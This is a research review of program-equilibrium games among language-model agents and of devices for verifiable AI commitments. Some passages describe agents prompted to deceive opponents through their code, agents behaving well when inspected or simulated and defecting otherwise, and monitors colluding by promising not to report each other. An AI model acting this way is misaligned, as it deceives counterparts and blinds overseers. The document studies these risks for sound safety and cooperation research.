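In the main experiment, two agents built on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 played each other in ten matches of ten rounds each. Before every match, each agent saw the history and the opponent's previous program, wrote a plan in English and then turned it into Python. During the match, each program also received the opponent's current code. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing.

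Each agent had one of three goals. Selfish agents aimed to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents aimed to do the same without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. The prompt for deceptive agents encouraged them to mislead the opponent whenever that would help them, including through how they wrote their code.

Besides the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Each player has an incentive to take both colours, but both score higher if each takes only its own. Training data contain many strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and probably far fewer for the Coin Game.

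Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten matches and settled on variants of tit for tat, while in the Coin Game they mostly became more complicated.

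Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced how each program used its opponent's code, and found that programs relied on it most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted between matches, and only 9.9 percent of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. By the end, the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment looked much like an ordinary repeated game, where tit for tat can sustain cooperation without anyone reading code.

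This experiment had no condition in which the same agents played with the code hidden, so we can't tell what reading the code added. The agents might have cooperated anyway. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tend to cooperate in two standard games if the prompt asks them to maximise their payoff over several rounds and mentions that the game isn't zero-sum.

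A smaller experiment, in which researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar but not identical code (a looser version of CliqueBot), has a similar problem. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten runs, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the code analysis was inconclusive, and two programs that both fell back on it would cooperate without recognising each other's code as similar. The prompt also suggested counting words such as "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, a check that a defector can easily get around.

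### Which goals survive selection

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then asked which type of agent would spread. They put each type's average payoff against every type into a three-by-three table and applied replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture.

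The selfish agents' success in the Coin Game is the more worrying result, because real tasks probably resemble the Coin Game more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that tit for tat helps cooperative agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is easy to program, while a reciprocal strategy for the Coin Game has to account for positions and timing. If so, models that are better at programming might cooperate where Kimi-K2 could not. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would test this.

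The paper describes the stable populations as approximate program equilibria. This description is too strong, because the populations only had to withstand agents with two other prompts, not every possible replacement program. "Deceptive" refers to an agent's instructions, which the agent may fail to carry out.

In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent wrote a program that differed considerably from its plan. Before the ninth match, it worked out that its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule. It planned to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own moves and choose the best move, and to disguise this with a decoy function and a misleading comment about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program contains no decoy and no comments (the coding prompt forbade comments), so the look-ahead is easy to see. The program also appears to mix up the two coins when it predicts the opponent's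 move, so its predictions would often have been wrong.

### Strategies written in prose

Glass argues that once a language model has to interpret the opponent's code, the code adds little, and players might as well submit a description of their strategy. In the resulting game, a dictator reads the other player's description and either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. An amount $v$ is worth $\ln(1+v)$, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

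Over the two roles, the payoffs to a pair of strategies form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, the sharer gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55.

Glass ran a tournament with nine short documents and used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide what each would do in every pairing. The winner was Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. The document that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last.

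Mirror is the prose version of MirrorBot. When it plays against itself, its instructions allow both players to share or both to take. The language model chose to share. In one recorded decision, it compared Mirror with tit for tat and called the strategy "cooperative in nature". Glass accepts that the cooperative outcome comes from the interpreter, not the strategy. If each player used its own interpreter, the two interpreters might disagree.

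So far, different interpreters mostly agree. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. Safety filters blocked Claude Fable 5 in eight cases, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those. All the disagreements involved strategies that depend on how a player treats third parties.

Two such strategies came second and third. One, the Cooperation coalition, punishes players who share with defectors. The other, Chivalry, punishes anyone who would take from an unconditional cooperator. Both reward cooperation and punish defection, but each treats the other as an offender, so they take from each other. An experiment that only tests whether an agent is conditionally cooperative would miss this conflict.

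None of the nine documents tries to trick the interpreter, and the rules banned secret handshakes between strategies. A self-interested player would have good reason to write a document that sounds reciprocal to a language model but still lets the player take. This is easier in prose than in code, because one can always run code to see what it does.

### Replies to known code

Lin and colleagues use code-reading to help agents learn. Their method starts with two programs. A language model, o4-mini, reads the second program and writes a replacement for the first to play against it. The system runs the replacement and gives the model any error messages and a record of the game so that it can revise its work. The model then improves the second program against the first in the same way. At the end, the system keeps the pair that earned the highest total payoff.

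They tried this in three small games in which both players receive the same payoff, and the programs reached the best outcome almost at once in each. The hardest of the three, the Climbing Game, has these payoffs:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The programs reached the payoff of 11. The reason is not obvious, because literal best replies lead there only if one program plays action 1 from the start. If the column player begins with action 3, the best reply is 3, and the best reply to that is 2. Both players then stay at 2 and earn 7. Either the first program already played action 1, or the model went beyond its immediate task and chose the action best for both players.

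The fourth task was a foraging game on a grid, where two agents had to pick up each item of food together. Some episodes came close to the best known score, but average performance varied widely and fell in the later stages.

The paper presents the method as a practical form of program equilibrium, but these tasks can't show that. The players have no reason to defect because they share the payoff in the small games and need each other to collect any food in the foraging game. The best outcome in each small game is already a Nash equilibrium of the base game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the literal best reply to any program that doesn't read its opponent's code is to defect. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also uses a language model to write best replies as readable code and reports performance competitive with standard methods. Both papers give stronger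 evidence that models can write good strategies than they do that readable strategies make cooperation stable.

### Players that read each other's parameters

Most trained systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on parameters and not on readable instructions. Todorov and colleagues study the simplest case, in which each player $i$ chooses one number $\theta_i$ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

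$$p_i = \sigma(\theta_i + \gamma\,\theta_{-i}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The coupling $\gamma$ measures how strongly a player responds to the other's parameter. At $\gamma = 0$ neither player responds to the other, as in the ordinary game.

Suppose both parameters start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time. Each player then adjusts its own parameter in whichever direction raises its payoff. With the standard payoffs, the calculation for player 1 is as follows.

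1. If player 1 raises $\theta_1$ slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises by a small amount $\delta$. Player 2's probability rises by $\gamma\delta$.
2. Player 1's extra cooperation costs it 2 when player 2 cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 when player 2 defects (0 instead of 1). The average cost is $\tfrac{3}{2}\delta$.
3. Player 2's extra cooperation gains player 1 3 when player 1 cooperates (3 instead of 0) and 4 when it defects (5 instead of 1). The average gain is $\tfrac{7}{2}\gamma\delta$.
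4. Raising $\theta_1$ therefore pays if $\tfrac{7}{2}\gamma > \tfrac{3}{2}$, which means $\gamma > \tfrac{3}{7}$, or about 0.43.

For general payoffs, let $T$ be the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating alone. The threshold is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{T + P - R - S}{R + T - P - S},$$

provided the denominator is positive. In simulations of four games with 20 random starts each, learning switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted value.

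The threshold of 3/7 holds only near the starting point. When both players cooperate with probability $p$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $(1+p)/(4-p)$, which rises from 1/4 near full defection to 2/3 near full cooperation. At a coupling of 0.5, two players who move together would therefore stop at $p = 2/3$. The threshold near full cooperation, also 2/3, equals the minimum probability with which ε-GroundedFairBot must copy its opponent to make defection unprofitable.

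Even a coupling above 2/3 may not make cooperation an equilibrium, as Todorov and colleagues show for $\gamma = 0.7$. If both players set their parameters to 5, they almost always cooperate and earn 3 each. If player 1 switches to −5, it cooperates only 18 percent of the time, while player 2 still cooperates 82 percent of the time, and player 1 earns about 3.9. Small changes to the parameter don't reveal this gain. At a coupling of 1.5, the switch no longer raises player 1's payoff, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. An experimenter who sees two learners settle on cooperation should therefore check whether either could gain from a large change of strategy.

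In the experiments so far, the coupling was fixed in advance, but Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached cooperation, while those that started with no response to either player's parameter did not reliably do so. There were only five runs per condition. A likely reason for the failures is that responding to the opponent brings no immediate reward. It helps only if the opponent becomes more cooperative as a result, and simple learning does not account for that later effect.

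*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) had found much the same with learners that could predict each other's moves. Each learner adjusted how often to simulate its opponent and how to respond to the result, so it could in principle become ε-GroundedFairBot. Simple learners always ended in mutual defection. Even when Hutter started them close to ε-GroundedFairBot, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Against a nearly perfect reciprocator, cooperating unconditionally is slightly better than continuing to simulate, so both learners simulated less often and defection became advantageous again.

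Hutter tested learners that take into account how their own choices will change what the opponent learns. These cooperated reliably in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned about 29 of the 30 points available for mutual cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite Hutter's paper as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperation, which describes only part of its results.

The same learners did badly in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A learner that looked further ahead could push its opponent into swerving, and averaged 33 points to the opponent's 9.8 in one pairing. In some versions, when both looked far ahead, each expected the other to swerve and they crashed.

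Together with the similarity experiments of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, this makes three studies in which cooperation was possible but simple learning from scratch rarely produced it. Language models may be different because their training data includes discussions of tit for tat, so their starting point is more like a high coupling than none.

### How these experiments can mislead

Prior knowledge also makes results hard to interpret. SPARC's strategies come from a public library, so even with the names removed, a model may recognise tit for tat from its logic without tracing what the code does. Similarly, agents that converge on tit for tat may be recalling a well-known strategy instead of working out that cooperation benefits them.

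A submitted program also binds its author for only one match. The Kimi-K2 agents could write an entirely different program for the next one, and a deployed agent usually acts through the model itself, which nobody can read the way they can read a program. An agent could submit cooperative code when others inspect its code and behave differently elsewhere, so we can learn much less from these experiments about the models than about the programs.

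Language models used as judges add another source of error. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had GPT-4o label each program as, for example, a countermeasure, an attempt at exploitation or a feint. They gave it both the agent's code and its English plan. They also prompted deceptive agents to describe any deception in the plan and conceal it in the code, so the judge may have counted feints that existed only in the plan, like the missing decoy in the Coin Game. Glass's check with two further models is good practice, but models can agree because they share a bias.

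Ten runs are also very few. If a behaviour never appears in ten independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 100 runs, the limit falls to 3 percent. Counting individual decisions instead of runs doesn't solve this. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected almost 32,000 decisions from models that chose their moves directly, but they came from seven tournaments, and decisions within a tournament influence one another.

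Finally, each Kimi-K2 agent faced one opponent built on the same model. Copies of a model may cooperate because they reason alike, regardless of the code they read. And with only two players, no pair can collude against a third, which is the form of collusion Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner want to study next.

### A protocol for language-model program games

A sounder experiment would not need new theory or much money. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than \$50 on all of theirs. It could include the following:

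1. Play a one-shot game as well as a repeated one. In a one-shot game there is no history, so a program that cooperates conditionally has to use the opponent's code.
2. Compare agents that see the opponent's real code, no code, and the code of some other agent. If the results are the same in all three conditions, reading made no difference. Further conditions can reveal only part of the code, to look for the thresholds that appear under partial transparency.
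3. Generate new games with unfamiliar rules and labels, so that agents can't rely on strategies they have memorised.
4. Freeze each program before the opponent reads it and run exactly that version. Record the plan, the code and the moves separately. Then let the model play some games directly, to see whether it behaves as its programs do.
5. Include known opponents such as DefectBot, CooperateBot and CliqueBot, along with programs and documents written to fool a language model. An agent that cooperates with DefectBot hasn't understood the game.
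6. Test whether the final programs are close to equilibrium. Give a strong model both programs and a fixed budget, ask it to write a more profitable replacement for one of them, and report the largest gain. A failed search doesn't prove that no better program exists, but a successful one disproves the equilibrium.
7. Measure results by payoffs and moves wherever possible. If a language model has to label strategies, hide the agents' goals and plans from it and compare a sample of its labels with those of people.
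8. Fix the number of independent runs in advance, and use several current models, both against copies of themselves and against each other.
9. Add a third player, or an outsider who loses when the others cooperate. Otherwise the experiment can't distinguish useful cooperation from collusion, a problem that pricing experiments face directly.

Comparing code-reading with other ways of supporting cooperation would also help. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents under several mechanisms, including repetition, reputation and contracts, and finds that one well-designed proposal is often enough for all the agents to cooperate, especially if it is a contract. Glass suggests adding published strategies to that benchmark. If agents cooperate just as well with a simple contract, there may be little reason to make them read each other's code.

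## Building commitments that other agents can verify

In the cases so far, the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Tournament organisers ensure this, but two companies whose agents meet online have no organiser. Suppose one of the two hospitals promises that its purchasing agent will order only what the hospital needs. The promise changes the order placed by the other hospital's agent only if the first hospital can't go back on it, the other agent learns of it before ordering, and the other agent can check that it governs the order actually sent. Published software often doesn't meet the last condition, because a company can publish one program and run another.

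A secret commitment usually achieves little, because the other side can't see it and respond. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) cites an argument that secretly hiring an agent can't really change a game's equilibrium, and a reply that it sometimes can under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

### Unconditional and conditional commitments

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that unconditional commitments don't lead to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because whatever one player commits to do, the other still earns more by defecting. Conditional commitments can, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that they are much harder for an agent to build alone, probably because it has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Most conditional commitments that people use require everyone's consent,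 as contracts do.

Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by \$50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the second player's move, and the second commits to playing the opposite of the first player's move, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments.

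Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A shop's advertisement must then set a price for every advertisement its rival could print. "We charge \$500 but will match any posted price" meets this requirement. It is also bad for customers, because if every shop promises to match, undercutting wins no business and each shop does best by charging the monopoly price.

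### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their model with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or go without. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everyone else. With the standard payoffs, the row player earns:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | None, cooperates | None, defects |
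|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **None, cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **None, defects** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Choosing a flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other choice in every column, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose one. Flexible lawyers behave much like CliqueBot, except that they recognise a type of lawyer instead of an exact text.

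The general theorem is that, in any two-player game with finitely many actions, one set of devices can sustain any payoffs the players could produce together, including with a shared lottery, as long as each player gets at least its minimax value. The devices are voluntary, so either player can choose an action without committing, and the other player's device can't react to which action that is.

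In the proof, each player submits a plan $x_i$, a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and a fallback action $s_i$. A plan assigns an outcome of the base game to every number between 0 and 1. The devices then play

$$R = \begin{cases} x(r_1 + r_2 \bmod 1) & \text{if } x_1 = x_2 = x, \\ (s_1, s_2) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point.

For example, a plan could have both players cooperate if the number the devices use is below 0.5, and otherwise have Row cooperate and Column defect. With the standard payoffs, Row averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. If Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3, so the devices use the fractional part, 0.3, and both players cooperate.

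1. Column picks its number at random, with every value equally likely. The combined number is then equally likely to fall anywhere, whatever Row picks, so Row can't tilt the lottery.
2. If Row submits a different plan or declines to commit, Column's fallback takes effect. Column's fallback is whatever holds Row to its minimax value, here defection, so Row gets at most 1.
3. The same holds for Column, so neither player gains by changing its submission alone.

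This adds a shared lottery to Tennenholtz's program folk theorem, in which players randomise independently. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Players who randomise independently can get at most 3.125 each on average, while players who flip a shared coin to decide who gives way get 5 each on average.

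The players still have to submit the same plan, which they can usually agree on by talking first. Kalai and colleagues compare the requirement to a property office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They treat commitment devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which ones could exist in practice.

### Devices that exist

| | What it establishes | Cost with a large model | Who could override it |
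|---|---|---|---|
| **Published code** | What the owner claims to run | Very low, but open weights give the model away | Whoever runs the server |
| **Smart contract** | The rule that moves the money | Low if the model runs elsewhere | Those who order transactions or can upgrade the contract |
| **Attested hardware** | Which software the machine loaded | About 1–3% of throughput | The chip maker, or anyone who breaks the chip's protection |
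| **Cryptographic proof** | That a committed model produced an output | About 40–90 times the computation | Nobody, for the proved statement itself |
| **Escrow** | That money is at stake | A deposit, whatever the model's size | The holder of the money, or whoever judges a breach |
| **Legal contract** | What the parties owe each other | Legal fees and delay | Courts, or a party that would rather pay damages |

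**Published code** can include model weights. A published fingerprint of the code lets readers check that they all have the same version, but doesn't show that the server runs that version. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that one weakness of program equilibrium is that code could be changed after inspection.

**Smart contracts** are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and they pay out automatically when their conditions are met. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) recommends them mainly for finance and supply chains. The contract can hold the hospitals' money and apply the agreed rule, but it can't inspect a warehouse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that such software devices will be more useful in the short term than devices that rely on courts or social norms, provided that a reliable digital source supplies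 the facts. Running a large language model inside a contract is far too expensive because the computers on the network repeat one another's work. The model has to run elsewhere and send in its decision, so the other parties again need a way to check what produced that decision.

On a blockchain, the middleman who assembles the next batch of transactions sees them first and can insert their own trade ahead of someone else's. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for blockchain organisations, take this as a warning for research on AI cooperation, which often assumes a trusted mediator. A mediator that can simulate every agent can exploit what it learns. It could also take a bribe to misreport an agent's parameters, and no single agent would have evidence of the fraud. The agents might cheat too, by feeding the mediator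 false information or blocking a rival's messages.

Sun and colleagues propose replacing the mediator with cryptography and blockchains, and testing AI agents on blockchains because the real money there attracts attackers. They distinguish commitment devices secured by proofs from those that rely on monitoring and penalties. In 2023 nearly everyone used the second kind, because proofs could handle networks only about as large as GPT-2 and made them take 10 to 20 times as long to run.

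**Attested hardware** runs software in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip signs a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, and a remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with this protection on and off. A well-configured system lost 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, and a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 percent on four GPUs. Poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent, and training lost 10 to 13 percent.

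Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and they measured only speed and assumed the security works. Older chips protect less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt the GPU's memory or the direct links between GPUs, though the next generation does. Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that it ties users to particular chips. The measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch, so the signature remains valid even if the approved software later fetches new instructions.

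**Cryptographic proofs** remove the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint, and attaches to each reply a proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. The prover in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to handle 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, or about 0.02 seconds per token. That costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable doesn't hide the weights, so it suits open models.

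FlashProve does hide them. Anthropic introduced it in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the following figures. On a 400-billion-parameter model, one GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, at 72 to 94 times the cost of ordinary serving. The proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match.

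Each of these systems is limited in what it proves. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks a single token, the model's top choice after a given text, and doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks whole replies, but only from a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. That version's top choice matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions, so the provider has to serve the altered version. Song's system works with ordinary arithmetic and checks random samples of the computation. At its default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know whether a cheaper model is answering, but it is useless for a commitment, because changing one token can turn "cooperate" into "defect". Lowering the tolerance to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by 6.6 and still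 allows that one-token change. If the whole decision is one token, FlashProve's default could be the better fit.

A much faster method checks only a few randomly chosen paths through the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. Such spot checks are better suited to repeated audits than to a single high-stakes decision.

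The model's reply is also only part of what an agent does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier proof systems cover one run of the model but not the tools, so a provider could invent a tool's results to steer the agent. For example, a hospital could prove that its model ordered 100 units when given a certain stock report, but the proof wouldn't show that the report was true or that the hospital sent that order.

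**Escrow** makes breaking a promise expensive. Suppose each player deposits $d$ with a third party and loses it if the third party catches it defecting, which happens with probability $\pi$. With the standard payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases if

$$\pi d > 2.$$

A deposit of 2.3 is enough if the third party catches nine defections in ten, but it has to exceed 20 if the third party catches only one in ten. The third party should also return the deposit if the other side never pays in, which makes the commitment conditional. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work badly when a rare breach can be very profitable, and mention a loss of \$20 million from an exploit of this kind.

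**Legal contracts** are slow, and *Conditional Recall* adds that they never specify everything and are expensive to enforce. But they bind the principal as well as the program, so they can forbid the principal from replacing the agent or acting through another one. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so the two hospitals could sue over a breach of their deal but the two price-fixing sellers could not, whereas a smart contract would execute both deals.

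### Knowing which model runs

Even a perfect device of this sort establishes only which program is running. Reading CliqueBot's code also reveals what it will do, but neither people nor other agents can predict what a language model will do by reading its weights. A buyer may know exactly which weights and prompt a seller's agent uses and still not know whether it will cheat.

Proofs of computation don't close this gap, because they cover outputs the model has already produced and don't show what it would do with a different input. A conditional commitment also covers cases that never arise, such as what the agent would have done if the other side had defected.

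Proofs could still make simulation possible without access to the weights. The buyer would send the seller a test input, and the seller would run the committed model on it and return the output with a proof. This would provide the simulation step that ε-GroundedFairBot needs, but every simulation would require a proof. The method still fails if the model can tell the test from the real negotiation.

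The more practical solution is to put the binding part of the commitment outside the neural network. Each hospital could route its agent's orders through a short program that rejects any order above the declared need, as long as the other hospital runs the same program. The model would still decide everything else. Attested hardware could easily show that the program is in place, and the program is short enough for people to read. Kalai and colleagues asked what happens when a device only narrows a player's choices and the player makes the final one, but they left the question for later work.

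This works only for promises that are easy to state in code, and only if the agent has no other way to act. A minimum price takes one line of code, as does "never file a report about the other monitor". Nobody knows how to write "examine the other monitor's work carefully and report what you find" as a filter on outputs. The harmful promise is therefore easier to enforce than the useful one, so overseers should make sure that monitors can't change the software around them.

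### Revealing information only to committed partners

Sometimes the obstacle is private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

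For example, suppose the territory is worth 1, country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 refuses this offer, and they fight.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point, and country 1 could exploit it in a sneak attack that takes, say, another 0.2 from country 2. Country 1 would offer 0.6 and then attack, leaving country 2 with 0.4. So a strong country 2 keeps its army secret and goes to war.

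The solution is a device that admits the inspectors only if country 1's own device commits it to making a fair offer and not attacking. Country 1 commits to offering 0.7 to a strong opponent. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for devices that control both actions and disclosure. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when the players can jointly achieve it and each player, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could secure if the others shared their private information only with each other and punished it. An earlier theorem without verified disclosure also required that no player could gain by pretending to have different information. Verified disclosure removes this requirement, which rules out many efficient deals.

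Conditions on disclosure matter only when an agent can't reveal the useful fact without also revealing a dangerous one. If country 2 had no weak point, it would willingly show inspectors a strong army, so a refusal would reveal that its army was weak. Conditions would also be unnecessary if the inspectors could see only the army. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face this problem when proving something about themselves means handing over source code or a whole neural network. Proofs that hide the weights could help by revealing one fact at a time.

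DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program version, which extends ε-GroundedFairBot. Each program simulates the others to decide whether to disclose its private information and how to act. The programs share random numbers so that they all stop simulating together. They must not have access to their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program with that information could behave well in the simulations and defect in the real game. Like ε-GroundedFairBot, the program is slightly exploitable, and the loss can include private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe these abilities as out of reach for the systems of 2022 and offer the theory as an upper limit on cooperation.

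### A checklist for testing a device

Testers could have two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money with a commitment device, and then attack the device, since a weak one may be worse than none and the same devices can also make threats credible. They should also include honest pairs, to count how often the device punishes an agent that kept the agreement.

1. **Substitute another program.** Let the other side complete its checks, then change the weights, the prompt or the surrounding code before the agent acts. Repeat this with an approved program that downloads new instructions after launch, and with a second agent that acts for the same principal elsewhere. The device fails if the changed action takes effect before the other side finds out.
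2. **Add a side agreement.** Have an outsider secretly pay one player to defect. Once the commitment is in force, no payment should change the action. Before that, any payment above 2 makes it worthwhile to drop CliqueBot and defect, so testers should record the smallest bribe that works and whether the other side could have noticed it.
3. **Let the principal override it.** Ask the owner to order a defection, withdraw the deposit, restore an old version of the server or use an upgrade key. Then do the same with help from the cloud provider or the chip maker. List everyone who can succeed alone, how long it takes them and whether the other side gets a warning in time to respond.
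4. **Supply false facts.** Report a defection that never happened, or hide one that did, and see who can correct the record before the device pays out or punishes.
5. **Take the other party offline.** If the device cooperates when it gets no answer, a player can fall silent on purpose, defect and earn 5. If it defects, each outage cuts both payoffs from 3 to 1, and a rival who profits from the quarrel has a reason to cause outages. A device can also hold both actions until both sides have answered, but then either side can block the deal by staying silent. Testers should try a short failure, a long one and one that begins just after the first player has become bound.

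## Checking commitments for threats, races and unfair bargains

A device that passes all of these tests binds its owner to a threat as firmly as to a promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma an unconditional commitment gains a player nothing. In Chicken it can gain a lot, and that is where the trouble starts. Each player can yield or demand:

| | Column yields | Column demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
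| **Row demands** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

The best reply to a demand is to yield, and the best reply to yielding is to demand. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomisation, and each player prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium both players randomise. If the opponent demands with probability $p$, a player is indifferent when

$$5(1-p) - 10p = 3(1-p) + p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{2}{13}.$$

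Both players then demand in $(2/13)^2$ of plays, or about 2.4 percent, and each earns 2.69 on average.

Now suppose Row can commit to demanding, and Column learns this before choosing. If Column is reasonable, it yields, because 1 is better than −10, and Row gets 5. Column can do the same to Row. If both commit to demanding before either learns of the other's commitment, both get −10.

Waiting to learn more doesn't look attractive to either agent. Suppose Row assigns probability $q$ to Column having already locked in a demand, and expects Column to yield otherwise. Committing now earns Row $5(1-q) - 10q$ on average, while waiting and then yielding earns $3(1-q) + q$. As before, Row should commit whenever $q$ is below 2/13, or about 15 percent. Two agents that each put the chance at 10 percent will both commit and crash.

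A conditional commitment can sustain a payoff of 3 for each player if both submit a version of CliqueBot that yields to an exact copy of itself and demands against anything else. A player who switches to another program gets at most 1, so neither switches. But if one program contains a stray comment, the two are no longer exact copies, so both demand and each player now gets −10 instead of 1.

It is also unclear what a conditional program should do when it meets an opponent that has already locked in a demand. If it demands too, both crash, but if it yields, everyone has a reason to lock in. As a compromise, it can demand back with probability $r$, which leaves the aggressor with $5 - 15r$ on average. That is less than 3 if $r$ is above 2/15, so demanding back 14 percent of the time makes aggression unprofitable. This deters only opponents that learn of the policy before they commit.

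### The commitment races problem

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this pressure is general. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. The order that matters is set by what each agent has learned, not by clock time, because an agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. All would benefit from learning more before anyone commits, but each benefits from committing early, when it knows least.

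People rarely fight ruinous battles over threats. Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might, because an AI can bind itself by altering its code, while people can seldom bind themselves at will. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how that would have gone if she could have made any threat credible. He also expects reputation to restrain some AI systems less than it restrains people. His point about reputation seems right for rare, high-stakes encounters, but much less so for commercial agents that deal with each other daily and whose owners can go to court. He wrote in 2019 that he held these claims weakly, and added in 2020 that the problem was among the most important to think about.

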